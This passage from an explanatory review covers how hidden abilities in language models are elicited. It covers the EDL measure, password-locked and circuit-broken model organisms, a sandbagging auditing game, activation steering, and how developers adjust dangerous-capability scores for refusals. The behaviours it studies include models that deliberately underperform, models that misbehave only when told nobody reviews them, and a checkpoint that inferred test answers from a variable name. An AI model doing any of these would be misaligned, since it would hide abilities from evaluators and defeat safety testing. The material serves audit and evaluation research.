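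A single EDL value is hard to interpret, so the next table includes shorter runs that stop after ten examples, to show how EDL changes with the size of the training set. In the steady case, ten examples lower the loss only from 1 bit to about 0.91.

| Training examples | EDL, sudden fall | EDL per example | EDL, steady fall | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 bits | 0.27 bits | about 0.45 bits | about 0.045 bits |
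| 100 | 2.7 bits | 0.027 bits | about 45 bits | about 0.45 bits |

With more examples, EDL per example falls tenfold in the sudden case and rises tenfold in the steady one. Donoway and colleagues treat a continuous fall as a sign of elicitation and an early rise as a sign of teaching. The rise makes sense for skills with several parts. If a task requires ten facts and each random example contains one, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten. Until then, each new fact makes the others more useful.

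Elicitation can take very little information because the training data may only have to show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". One training example is enough to show which answer is wanted, and the model can already add.

EDL also excludes memorisation. If the labels are coin flips, the model might memorise all 100, but it would still need 1 bit to encode each new one, so its EDL would be about zero however long it trained.

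EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. If a lower learning rate made the sudden improvement come at the thirtieth example instead of the third, EDL would be 27 bits instead of 2.7, even though the model started with the same knowledge. Comparisons therefore need to use the same training procedure.

Chat models raise a further difficulty because suppression itself increases the starting loss. In the earlier example, post-training reduced the probability of a blunt but correct answer to about 0.17%, so encoding that answer as a label takes about 9.2 bits. Restoring the answer after three such examples would give an EDL of about 27 bits, ten times the figure for a model that started out guessing. An evaluator who considered only the total could then mistake a suppressed ability for one that training had taught. An overconfident model may also lower its loss by becoming better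 calibrated, with no gain in accuracy.

### When the model only learns the answer format

Light fine-tuning can raise a model's score just by teaching it the test's answer format, so quick improvement doesn't always indicate a hidden ability. If a test accepts only answers in the form "The answer is B", a model that writes "B, because..." scores zero. Fine-tuning on a few examples corrects the format, and the score may jump to 60% on questions the model could already answer.

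The same jump can occur in a model that lacks the ability being tested. On questions with four options, a model that writes answers in the wrong format scores 0%. After learning the format, it can score 25% by guessing. A fast improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the training recovered an ability.

EDL can give the same false impression when it includes the wording around the answer. Suppose each answer consists of nine tokens of standard wording, which at first take 3 bits each to encode, and one letter, which takes 2 bits because the model is guessing among four options. After three examples, the wording takes no bits, but the letter still takes 2. Over 100 examples, the EDL is 81 bits for the full text and zero for the letter alone. The full-text EDL per example would fall as the training set grew, just as it does in elicitation.

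Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that carry the answer. They also point out that when a model has to learn the format first, it can be hard to see that fine-tuning is teaching it something new. EDL per example may fall at first while the model learns the format and rise only later as it learns the task, so a short run might show only the fall.

### Testing the measure

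*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already had an ability, a few bits of information, sometimes from a single example, could recover a large share of the model's best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

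In their theoretical paper, Donoway and colleagues summarise accompanying experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with 1 billion. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

In the most informative experiment, researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The prior training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one of teaching to one of elicitation. This is close to an ideal control because the models being compared differ in a known piece of prior knowledge.

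The same experiments compared full fine-tuning with training only a small add-on to the model. When the goal was to elicit an existing ability, the add-on began to perform worse than full fine-tuning once the model absorbed more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter. When the goal was to teach a new ability, the threshold was about 1 bit per trained parameter. Donoway and colleagues observed these thresholds but have no theoretical explanation for them yet.

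The pre-teaching experiment shows that prior knowledge changes the pattern, but not what the pattern looks like when post-training has suppressed an ability the model learned in pretraining. Testing that would require measuring EDL on a base model and its chat version with the same training procedure. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to the reinforcement learning that brought out Qwen's mathematical ability by training only 13 parameters.

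### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden behaviour

A model may be able to do something but almost never do it. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tune models to recover capabilities locked behind a password. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations. Most language models can flatter a user or claim to have run code they never ran, so an auditor wants to know whether a particular model tends to do these things.

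Their method fine-tunes the model on obvious examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Another language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in responses to new prompts. The researchers repeat this with several fractions and calculate

**recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p ÷ score after training all the parameters**.

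If the behaviour scores 80 out of 100 after full training and 40 after training 5% of the parameters, recovered elicitability is 40/80, or 0.5. The fraction of parameters trained matters because almost any model will learn the behaviour if all of them can change, and none will if too few can. Between those extremes, a model that already has the tendency should learn faster than one that doesn't.

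The result means little without a comparison. A control model, which auditors believe lacks the behaviour, receives the same training. A control dataset contains examples of a different behaviour that nobody suspects in the target model. Kane and colleagues used both.

#### Models with planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first built five model organisms from Qwen3-8B. Each had a bad behavior, such as ignoring obvious risks or agreeing with faulty reasoning, that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review its responses. The researchers tried to bring out these behaviors with ten kinds of prompt, including some that supplied the first words of a bad answer or asked the model to play a different character. With these prompts, the model organisms misbehaved no more often than their controls.

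When the researchers fine-tuned only 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, all five model organisms showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the controls. They then trained every model organism on the examples for every behaviour. Four of the five recovered nearly all of their own planted behaviour but not the behaviours planted in the other models. The exception was the model with planted laziness, which means completing only part of a list of tasks. All five models struggled to learn laziness, including the one that already had it.

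The method also separated seven models from AuditBench, a test suite built by another group, from the Qwen3-14B model they came from. The training examples were related to the planted behaviour but were not direct examples of it. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation, the examples were arguments that companies should release advanced models quickly. The differences were clearest at 10% to 20% of the trainable parameters. But Kane and colleagues chose these seven models partly because their planted behaviours were clearly visible before fine-tuning, so the result may not extend to better-hidden behaviours.

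#### Behaviours that nobody planted

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released chat model, sometimes claims to have executed code when it has no way to do so. Kane and colleagues did not see this behaviour with ordinary test prompts, but another group's large automated search had found prompts that trigger it. The same search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users in anger or recommend hard drugs, so Kane and colleagues used these two behaviours as controls.

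With 5% of the parameters trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both controls. For models of this size, the 5% is a share of the parameters in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small add-on that is trained while the original weights stay frozen. The trained parameters therefore amounted to far less than 5% of the model's total.

This agrees with the prompt search, but the two control behaviours, abusing users and recommending drugs, may be harder to teach to any chat model, whatever its hidden tendencies. Developers train chat models hard against both, and much less against a false claim that sounds like an ordinary helpful answer. Running the same three datasets on a model known not to make false claims about code would help to settle which explanation is right.

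The researchers compared Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Gemma recovered this behaviour with 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters, while the other two models did not. In a separate test, Gemma learned to express distress with 5% of the parameters but needed at least 25% to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds. The best fraction varies between comparisons, so an auditor has to try several.

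These tests all measure behaviour, so they do not show that the method can find a missing capability. A model that can already flatter users only has to change how often it does so, whereas a model that cannot solve a problem has to learn how. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other auditing tools in a realistic audit, or report how often it raises false alarms or misses behaviours. The auditor must also suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and a positive result does not show which situations trigger it.

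### Making an answer likelier or bringing it within reach

All these experiments assume a difference between bringing out an ability and creating one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define it using a model's "accessible support", which is what the model can produce in practice with limited sampling, searching and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and creation if it extends the range. The limits are needed because a language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so without them almost any behaviour would count as something the model can already do.

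They distinguish four starting positions:

| Before training | Effect of successful training |
|---|---|
| The model produces the behaviour in ordinary sampling | Makes it more reliable |
| The behaviour appears only among many samples | Makes a rare behaviour common |
| The behaviour depends on a series of unlikely steps | May bring it within reach through search, tools or interaction |
| The model gives the behaviour effectively no probability | Has to supply something new |

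The first two rows are elicitation, even when the benchmark gain is large. Under the reweighting formula given earlier, training multiplies an answer's odds by exp(β × reward advantage). Suppose a correct answer starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. Its probability rises to about 13% if β times the reward advantage is 5, and to about 89% if that product is 9. On a test that scores only the model's most probable answer, the score could jump from zero to full marks between those two values, even though the model could already produce the answer before training.

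SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model mostly amplifies what is already there. The argument therefore also conflicts with the common view that SFT only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. It fits Yue and colleagues' results, in which distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve and RLVR did not.

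Li and Liu offer a way of thinking about the distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one, but they acknowledge that accessible support, the range of answers a model can realistically produce, has no unique measure. It depends on the starting model, the sampling method, how answers are checked and the computing budget. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 2% chance of appearing in 20 samples and is almost certain to appear in 10,000. Training the model to give that answer reliably would therefore count as creation with a budget of 20 samples and elicitation with a budget of 10,000.

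Recovering an ability is harder to distinguish from teaching a new one when the task is long. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole solution once in ten billion attempts on average, too rarely for an evaluator to find by sampling. But training that rewarded each step separately might reach it quickly, because the model already gets every step right some of the time. Whether the complete solution counts as a new ability depends on whether one looks at the steps or the whole.

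### Runs that recover and teach at once

When a task consists of many separate facts, one fine-tuning run can recover some and teach others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give the standard identifier codes for biomedical terms, including 800 from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of clinical abnormalities. The model's most probable answer was correct for 2.8% of these terms before training and 71.9% afterward.

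Before training, the researchers also sampled the model's answers at random to find codes it knew but didn't usually give. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a code. At any point in training, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code for which it had shown latent knowledge as one for which it had not. The overall score therefore combines recovered codes with new ones. Sorting the items before training gives some idea of the mix, though sampling can miss facts the model holds only weakly.

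Because the codes are arbitrary, learning the code for one disease feature gives no real information about the code for another. If fine-tuning on some codes improves recall of codes left out of that data, the model must have learned something about them beforehand.

Reinforcement learning can make the distinction even harder to draw, as one replication in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) shows. The researchers gave Ministral 3 8B zero, one, two or four examples of each of 12 physical mechanisms and tested whether reinforcement learning could build on them. A second random seed brought the total to 24 cases, with several in each training run. The model learned the mechanism in 15 of the 18 cases with examples and in two of the six without. The 50-percentage-point difference has a wide confidence interval (−20 to 94.4 points), and the result did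 not meet the researchers' preset criterion.

Both successes without examples involved the same mechanism, an error in radar measurements of velocity. The model's measured success rate on it was initially zero. A general warm-up on the model's own correct solutions, with no examples of this mechanism, raised the rate to between 0.2% and 1.1%, which was enough for reinforcement learning to raise it further. Before the warm-up, an evaluator would probably have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Yet the model learned the mechanism without seeing a worked example, so it is difficult to say that the training taught it in the ordinary sense.

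Across the two models in the study, reinforcement learning succeeded in all 22 cases with examples where the success rate was at least 2% after the warm-up. Below 0.5%, the rate did not predict whether reinforcement learning would succeed. Even at 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 600 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one correct answer, and seeing one would not show whether further training would make correct answers common.

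## Do elicitation methods find an ability that is known to be hidden?

Nobody knows the true ceiling of an ordinary chat model, so nobody can tell how much of the model's ability an elicitation method has missed. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, it has found nearly all of the hidden ability if the ceiling is 56%, but missed most of it if the ceiling is 80%.

Model organisms get around this problem. Researchers hide an ability behind a condition that they know, usually a password in the prompt, and measure the ceiling by supplying the password. They then try to recover the ability without it and calculate

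**share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)**.

If the model scores 40% when locked and 80% with the password, a rise to 55% recovers 15 of the 40 hidden points, or 37.5%.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models by training open models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when a password surrounded the question and weak answers when it did not. The strong answers usually came from a version of the same model that had been further trained on the task. The weak answers came from another model, usually a much smaller one, that had learned to imitate the strong answers but did so poorly.

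The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The study used separate problems to lock the model, elicit the ability and measure the final score. The demonstrations for elicitation came from GPT-4 or from reference answers, because a real evaluator would not know which answers the model could most easily imitate.

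On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, this took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice label and harder to memorise. An MMLU label is one letter out of four, so it carries at most two bits of information about what the evaluator wants.

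The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own ceilings. Adding more demonstrations did not bring them up to those ceilings. An evaluator without the password would see the score rise and then level off, and could easily mistake that level for the ceiling.

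Training on good demonstrations can fail to recover all of a hidden ability. In the code-explanation task, training on the reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its score with the password, but training on the strong model's own explanations did. The reference explanations were correct, but the locked model probably could not imitate them well.

#### How far the recovery spreads

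An evaluator may have demonstrations for only some of the problems they want to test, so Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on one category of problems and tested them on others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one category unlocked the rest completely. A model locked on both code and mathematics also recovered much of its performance on one after training on the other. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, though the results on MMLU varied by subject.

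However, demonstrations from an area outside the lock's training data were not very effective at removing the lock. So training that works well in areas where no ability is hidden may not bring out an ability hidden in another area.

#### When the evaluator can only score answers

For some tasks, an evaluator can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several kinds of reward-based training. In expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts. They repeated this 50 times. In iterated DPO, they repeatedly compared pairs of the model's own answers.

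These methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes if the locked model's weak answers were good enough to start from. They did worse on mathematics when the weak answers came from a model with 1 billion parameters that could barely solve the problems. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reward training had no good answers to reinforce.

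Expert iteration can fail when the locked model rarely produces a correct solution. If the model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has only a 6% chance of including a correct solution. If every attempt is wrong, the procedure trains the model on 64 wrong answers picked at random. The model then learns nothing useful, as with GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong.

### One demonstration in an auditing game

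The password experiments test whether an evaluator can recover an ability, but an evaluator may also want to know whether a gain means that something was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this through a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to identify which were underperforming on purpose.

Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Oak's trigger was a small change in the indentation of the list of tools. The other three had no hidden abilities, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the second team.

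Without access to training, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It relied heavily on changing the prompt and looking for suspicious gains, but many prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones, helped the harmless models at least as much as the locked ones. Cedar gained less from prompting than some of the harmless models, and the team said Cedar was the only model it would be confident in deploying.

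The team then gained permission to train the models and fine-tuned them on single correct demonstrations. This revealed Cedar's hidden ability, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Tests after the game showed that the same method would also have restored Oak's performance on the hacking exercises. In every locked model, the method recovered hidden ability on the task in the demonstration.

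Training was a poor measure of how much of each model's performance had been hidden. It raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but supplying the trigger raised it by only 13. By the formula above, training "recovered" about 270% of the hidden performance, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. The harmless models sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and they could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

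Some of these gains are also partly due to luck. The team saved the model at several points in training and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation, which inflates the result just as choosing the best of many prompts does.

Training on one task helped Cedar on others. For instance, a demonstration from GPQA Diamond raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. But demonstrations from other tasks did little to recover Oak's hidden ability, which fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found about areas outside the lock. An evaluator can therefore miss a narrowly hidden ability by training on the wrong task.

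### A lock that also disrupts the model's internal activity

Training for an ordinary password lock targets only the model's output. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a more resistant kind of model organism by adding circuit-breaking, which also changes the model's internal activity. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), researchers first install an ordinary password lock, then train a band of middle layers so that, when the password is missing, their activity points in a very different direction from before.

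Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds of organism, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken organism's abilities. Combining methods seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

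#### Steering that works if one knows the password

A later experiment shows that the verdict on steering depended on how the researchers steered. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activity with and without the password and found a direction in which the two differed. They then fixed the activity at its unlocked position along that direction:

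**new activity = h − (h · v)v + t v**.

Here h is the list of numbers representing the activity at one layer, v is the direction (with length one), and h · v is the activity's position along v. The formula replaces that position with t, the average position when the password is present.

In one small Qwen model, the activity's locked position was −28 and its unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the activity about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Moving it to zero, which is short of that point, recovered only about a third of the hidden performance on average. An evaluator who gradually strengthened the steering might see almost no improvement and stop just before the threshold.

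Setting the position along the learned direction to its unlocked value in five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. On the model organisms that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model. These results are evidence that steering can reach the ability, but an evaluator could not reproduce them without the password, because the method learns the direction and the target position from examples of the unlocked model. A version that did not use the password recovered about 28%.

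#### A complete miss

The same researchers built their own circuit-broken organism, on which the steering method recovered −11% of the hidden performance, meaning it slightly lowered the score. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19%. With the password, the model's accuracy was within four percentage points of the original model's, so the ability was almost fully intact. An evaluator who used all of these methods but didn't have the password would have concluded that the model mostly lacked the ability.

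When Le and colleagues steered the circuit-broken model organism released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the result depended on how they scored the answers. Steering appeared to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. But most of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Scoring only the answer letter can therefore make an ability seem to have returned when the model still can't use it in writing.

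### Worked examples against fine-tuning

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four of the organisms from *The Elicitation Game*. All four come from Mistral models, two base and two instruction-tuned. The fine-tuning changed either all the weights or only a LoRA add-on. The prefilled opening committed the model to giving the correct answer.

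The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which trains small adjustments to only some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The researchers choose heads whose activity becomes less closely linked to that of related heads when the model underperforms. The ± figures show how much the score varied across five training runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
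|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 21.5% ± 11.0 | 55.2% ± 5.2 | 34.0% ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 17.8% ± 4.2 | 58.4% ± 2.3 | 29.4% ± 10.7 |
| Adjusted attention heads | 52.3% ± 1.0 | 51.6% ± 1.7 | 57.1% ± 3.2 | 39.2% ± 5.8 |

Worked examples scored nearly 19 points higher than LoRA fine-tuning on the password-locked base organism, but 28 points lower on the circuit-broken one. An evaluator who used only worked examples would have found the ability hidden in the first organism and almost entirely missed the one hidden in the second, which scored 26.8% with that method, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

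Prefilling did better than both kinds of fine-tuning on both base organisms, but it scored no better than guessing on the circuit-broken instruct organism. Adjusting attention heads gave the most consistent results, although it was not the best method on every organism. This method also depends partly on prefilling, because the researchers used the prefilled model as a stand-in for honest behaviour when they chose the heads.

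#### Why fine-tuning did so badly on the simpler locks

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that one demonstration is often enough. The amount and kind of training may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, whereas the single demonstrations that unlocked Cedar and Oak were full transcripts of a model solving a task. Niyigaba and colleagues also used only four demonstrations in their main comparison. If they used four here too, that is far fewer than the few hundred that the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues needed on multiple-choice questions.

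With so few examples, the result of one training run is also unreliable. For LoRA runs on the password-locked base organism, scores within one standard deviation of the average ranged from 27% to 51%. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to answer badly and then fine-tuned it on correct answers. On a set of school science questions, it averaged 77.0% after training on four demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points, and 91.8% after training on sixteen, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

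Worked examples may also have been tested on models that were easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU-locked model to keep answering badly even after a worked example with a correct answer, so such prompts would probably do less well on that model. Worked examples also don't always help with models that have been instructed, but not trained, to underperform. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score by about 46 points but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score by about nine.

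#### The missing ceilings

The paper does not report each organism's score with its password, so the table shows which method did best but not how much any of them missed. An organism's ceiling is at least as high as its best result. Including combinations of methods, the best results are 58.4%, 52.7%, 60.8% and 39.2%, in column order. If the last organism's ceiling is above 50%, as the other three ceilings must be, every method left a good part of that organism's ability hidden.

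The small differences in the table don't matter much. The prompting scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 370, so a score near 58% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 0.8-point difference between worked examples and prefilling in the first column is three questions. The two reversals between worked examples and LoRA fine-tuning are too large for sampling error to explain.

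On circuit-broken models, the result of fine-tuning depends on who built the organism as well as on the method. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance in the organism built by Le and colleagues, but it raised the released base organism from near or below guessing level to more than 55%, even though both teams used the same general recipe. A method's success rate on one organism therefore poorly predicts its success rate on circuit-broken models in general.

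### Does planted hiding resemble ordinary suppression?

If ordinary post-training hides abilities, it does so as a side effect. Such abilities could be harder or easier to recover than locked ones, and there are reasons to expect either.

A password lock can be a simple switch, and the ability behind it is intact. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had trained the strong behaviour specifically for the task, so it may be easier to elicit than an ability that a chat model has not practised since pretraining. The weak answers also imitated the strong ones, which gave reward training something to improve. Reward training has no such starting point if a chat model never attempts a task in the right way.

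Locks are also usually added late in training, and late changes tend to be shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues taught very small models to apply sequences of simple functions, locking some by fine-tuning and training others from scratch with the lock in place. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), behaviour installed at an earlier stage also lasted longer under later harmless training. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that some model organisms lose their planted behaviour even after training on unrelated chat text. Commercial post-training is much longer and more varied than the training used to create most locks, so its side effects may be harder to reverse.

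On the other hand, ordinary post-training does not deliberately protect a hidden ability from evaluators, unlike circuit-breaking and the training that made the MMLU lock resist worked examples. Also, no natural prompt would contain the password, whereas a side effect of chat training may weaken as soon as the prompt looks less like a chat, as in the chess tests of OpenAI's models.

The two cases also differ in what is hidden. The organisms described here withhold correct answers to questions with a checkable solution, whereas post-training most often weakens variety, calibrated uncertainty and the ability to follow an unfamiliar person's views. None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning on one demonstration, or steering along one direction, would restore those abilities.

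How the organism is built can also affect the outcome. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes pairs of organisms that show their planted behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they handle ordinary conversation. If adding the lock has damaged the rest of the model, a failure to recover the ability may be due to that damage. A low score with the password would reveal the damage.

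Ordinary suppression has no equivalent of the password. In the one-sided training experiments of Dierking and colleagues, the loss of steerability was closer to a side effect, and the score before training was known. But that score came from the earlier weights, and the training could have destroyed part of the ability. The base checkpoint of a commercial chat model has the same limitation.

Failures to find hidden abilities in model organisms therefore carry over to chat models better than successes do. If fine-tuning fails to recover even one intact ability, then a failed search doesn't prove that an ability is absent, in a chat model or any other. A success shows only that the method can undo a particular kind of hiding, and it often doesn't transfer even from one kind of planted lock to another. Le and colleagues learned a steering direction from models that had been told to answer badly.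 When they applied it to models with a trained lock, it recovered about 0% of the hidden performance, although directions learned from the trained locks recovered nearly all of it.

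## Do current safety evaluations allow for hidden abilities?

Developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities before release and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. They publish the results in system cards, which are long safety reports on a single model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at the High level in biology can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and a model at the Critical level can, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly distinguishes CB-1 abilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 abilities, which concern novel ones. If a hidden ability keeps a score below a threshold, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

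The methods that OpenAI and Anthropic describe deal mostly with refusals, weak prompts and missing tools. They are much less likely to reveal an ability that post-training has weakened by accident.

### Testing the right version

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's classifiers, which screen for risky requests, block tasks such as writing exploits and most biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an older model then answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

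An evaluator who tests Fable through the ordinary product could be scoring a mixture of models, because an older model answers the questions that the classifiers block. Suppose the classifiers block 40% of the questions, and that Fable would get 90% of any set of questions right and the older model 50%. The measured score would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. Anthropic's own comparison avoids this problem. Help Net Security reports that, on a benchmark of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%.

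Disabling the classifiers does not remove refusals learned in training, so developers use helpful-only models to avoid them. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. The fully trained model refused, so the test did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version took part but performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own. Anthropic repeated the test with a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

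Outside testers sometimes get these versions too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The variants all came from the same checkpoint. One had its biological classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set that customers would get. The main finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was about safeguards. An early variant without classifiers rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

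### Counting refusals as correct answers

If a developer tests a model that still refuses some questions, it can correct the score afterwards. OpenAI counts each refusal in its High-level biology tests as a correct answer, which gives

**adjusted score = share answered correctly + share refused**.

The correction moved GPT-6 Astra's result on one test from below the threshold to above it. Most of the thresholds come from human experts' scores.

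| Biology test | Threshold | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and six mistakes. Astra would have needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly to reach 80%. It probably could have, since it was right on 86% of the questions it did answer.

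SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and reports accuracy on the rest. On the tacit-knowledge test this would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, close to OpenAI's 90%. The two methods diverge when refusals are common. If a model refused 40 of 60 questions, got ten right and got ten wrong, OpenAI's method would give 83% and SecureBio's 50%. SecureBio's method assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the others. OpenAI's does not, but it becomes less informative as refusals increase, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect and attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

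OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for abilities hidden by refusals. Both corrections treat a wrong answer as a real failure, even if it came from a poor prompt or from an ability that post-training had weakened. On the questions about published protocols, the adjusted score is equivalent to 49 correct answers out of 108, and ten more would have taken Astra over the threshold. This limitation did not affect the decision, because Astra passed the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

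### Critical-level tests with a helpful-only model

OpenAI has trained its models to refuse many of the requests that matter at the Critical level, so it also ran a helpful-only version of Astra on several of these tests. The tests use laboratory data as a stand-in for dangerous biological design work.

| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
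| Interactions between viruses and host cells (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in an evolving bacterial virus and its host's DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, so refusals do not seem to explain the low scores. All three results are well below the thresholds, but the thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI describes them as preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

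On a fourth test, which OpenAI is retiring, both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. There was always exactly one, but the instructions did not give the number. Given this number, a model could pick one protein at random and be right 20% of the time. A score of zero from a more capable model suggests a problem with how it answered, such as naming several candidates or none. OpenAI also found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true", so a test like this can overstate some models' ability as well as understate others'.

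### Better prompts, better tools and more attempts

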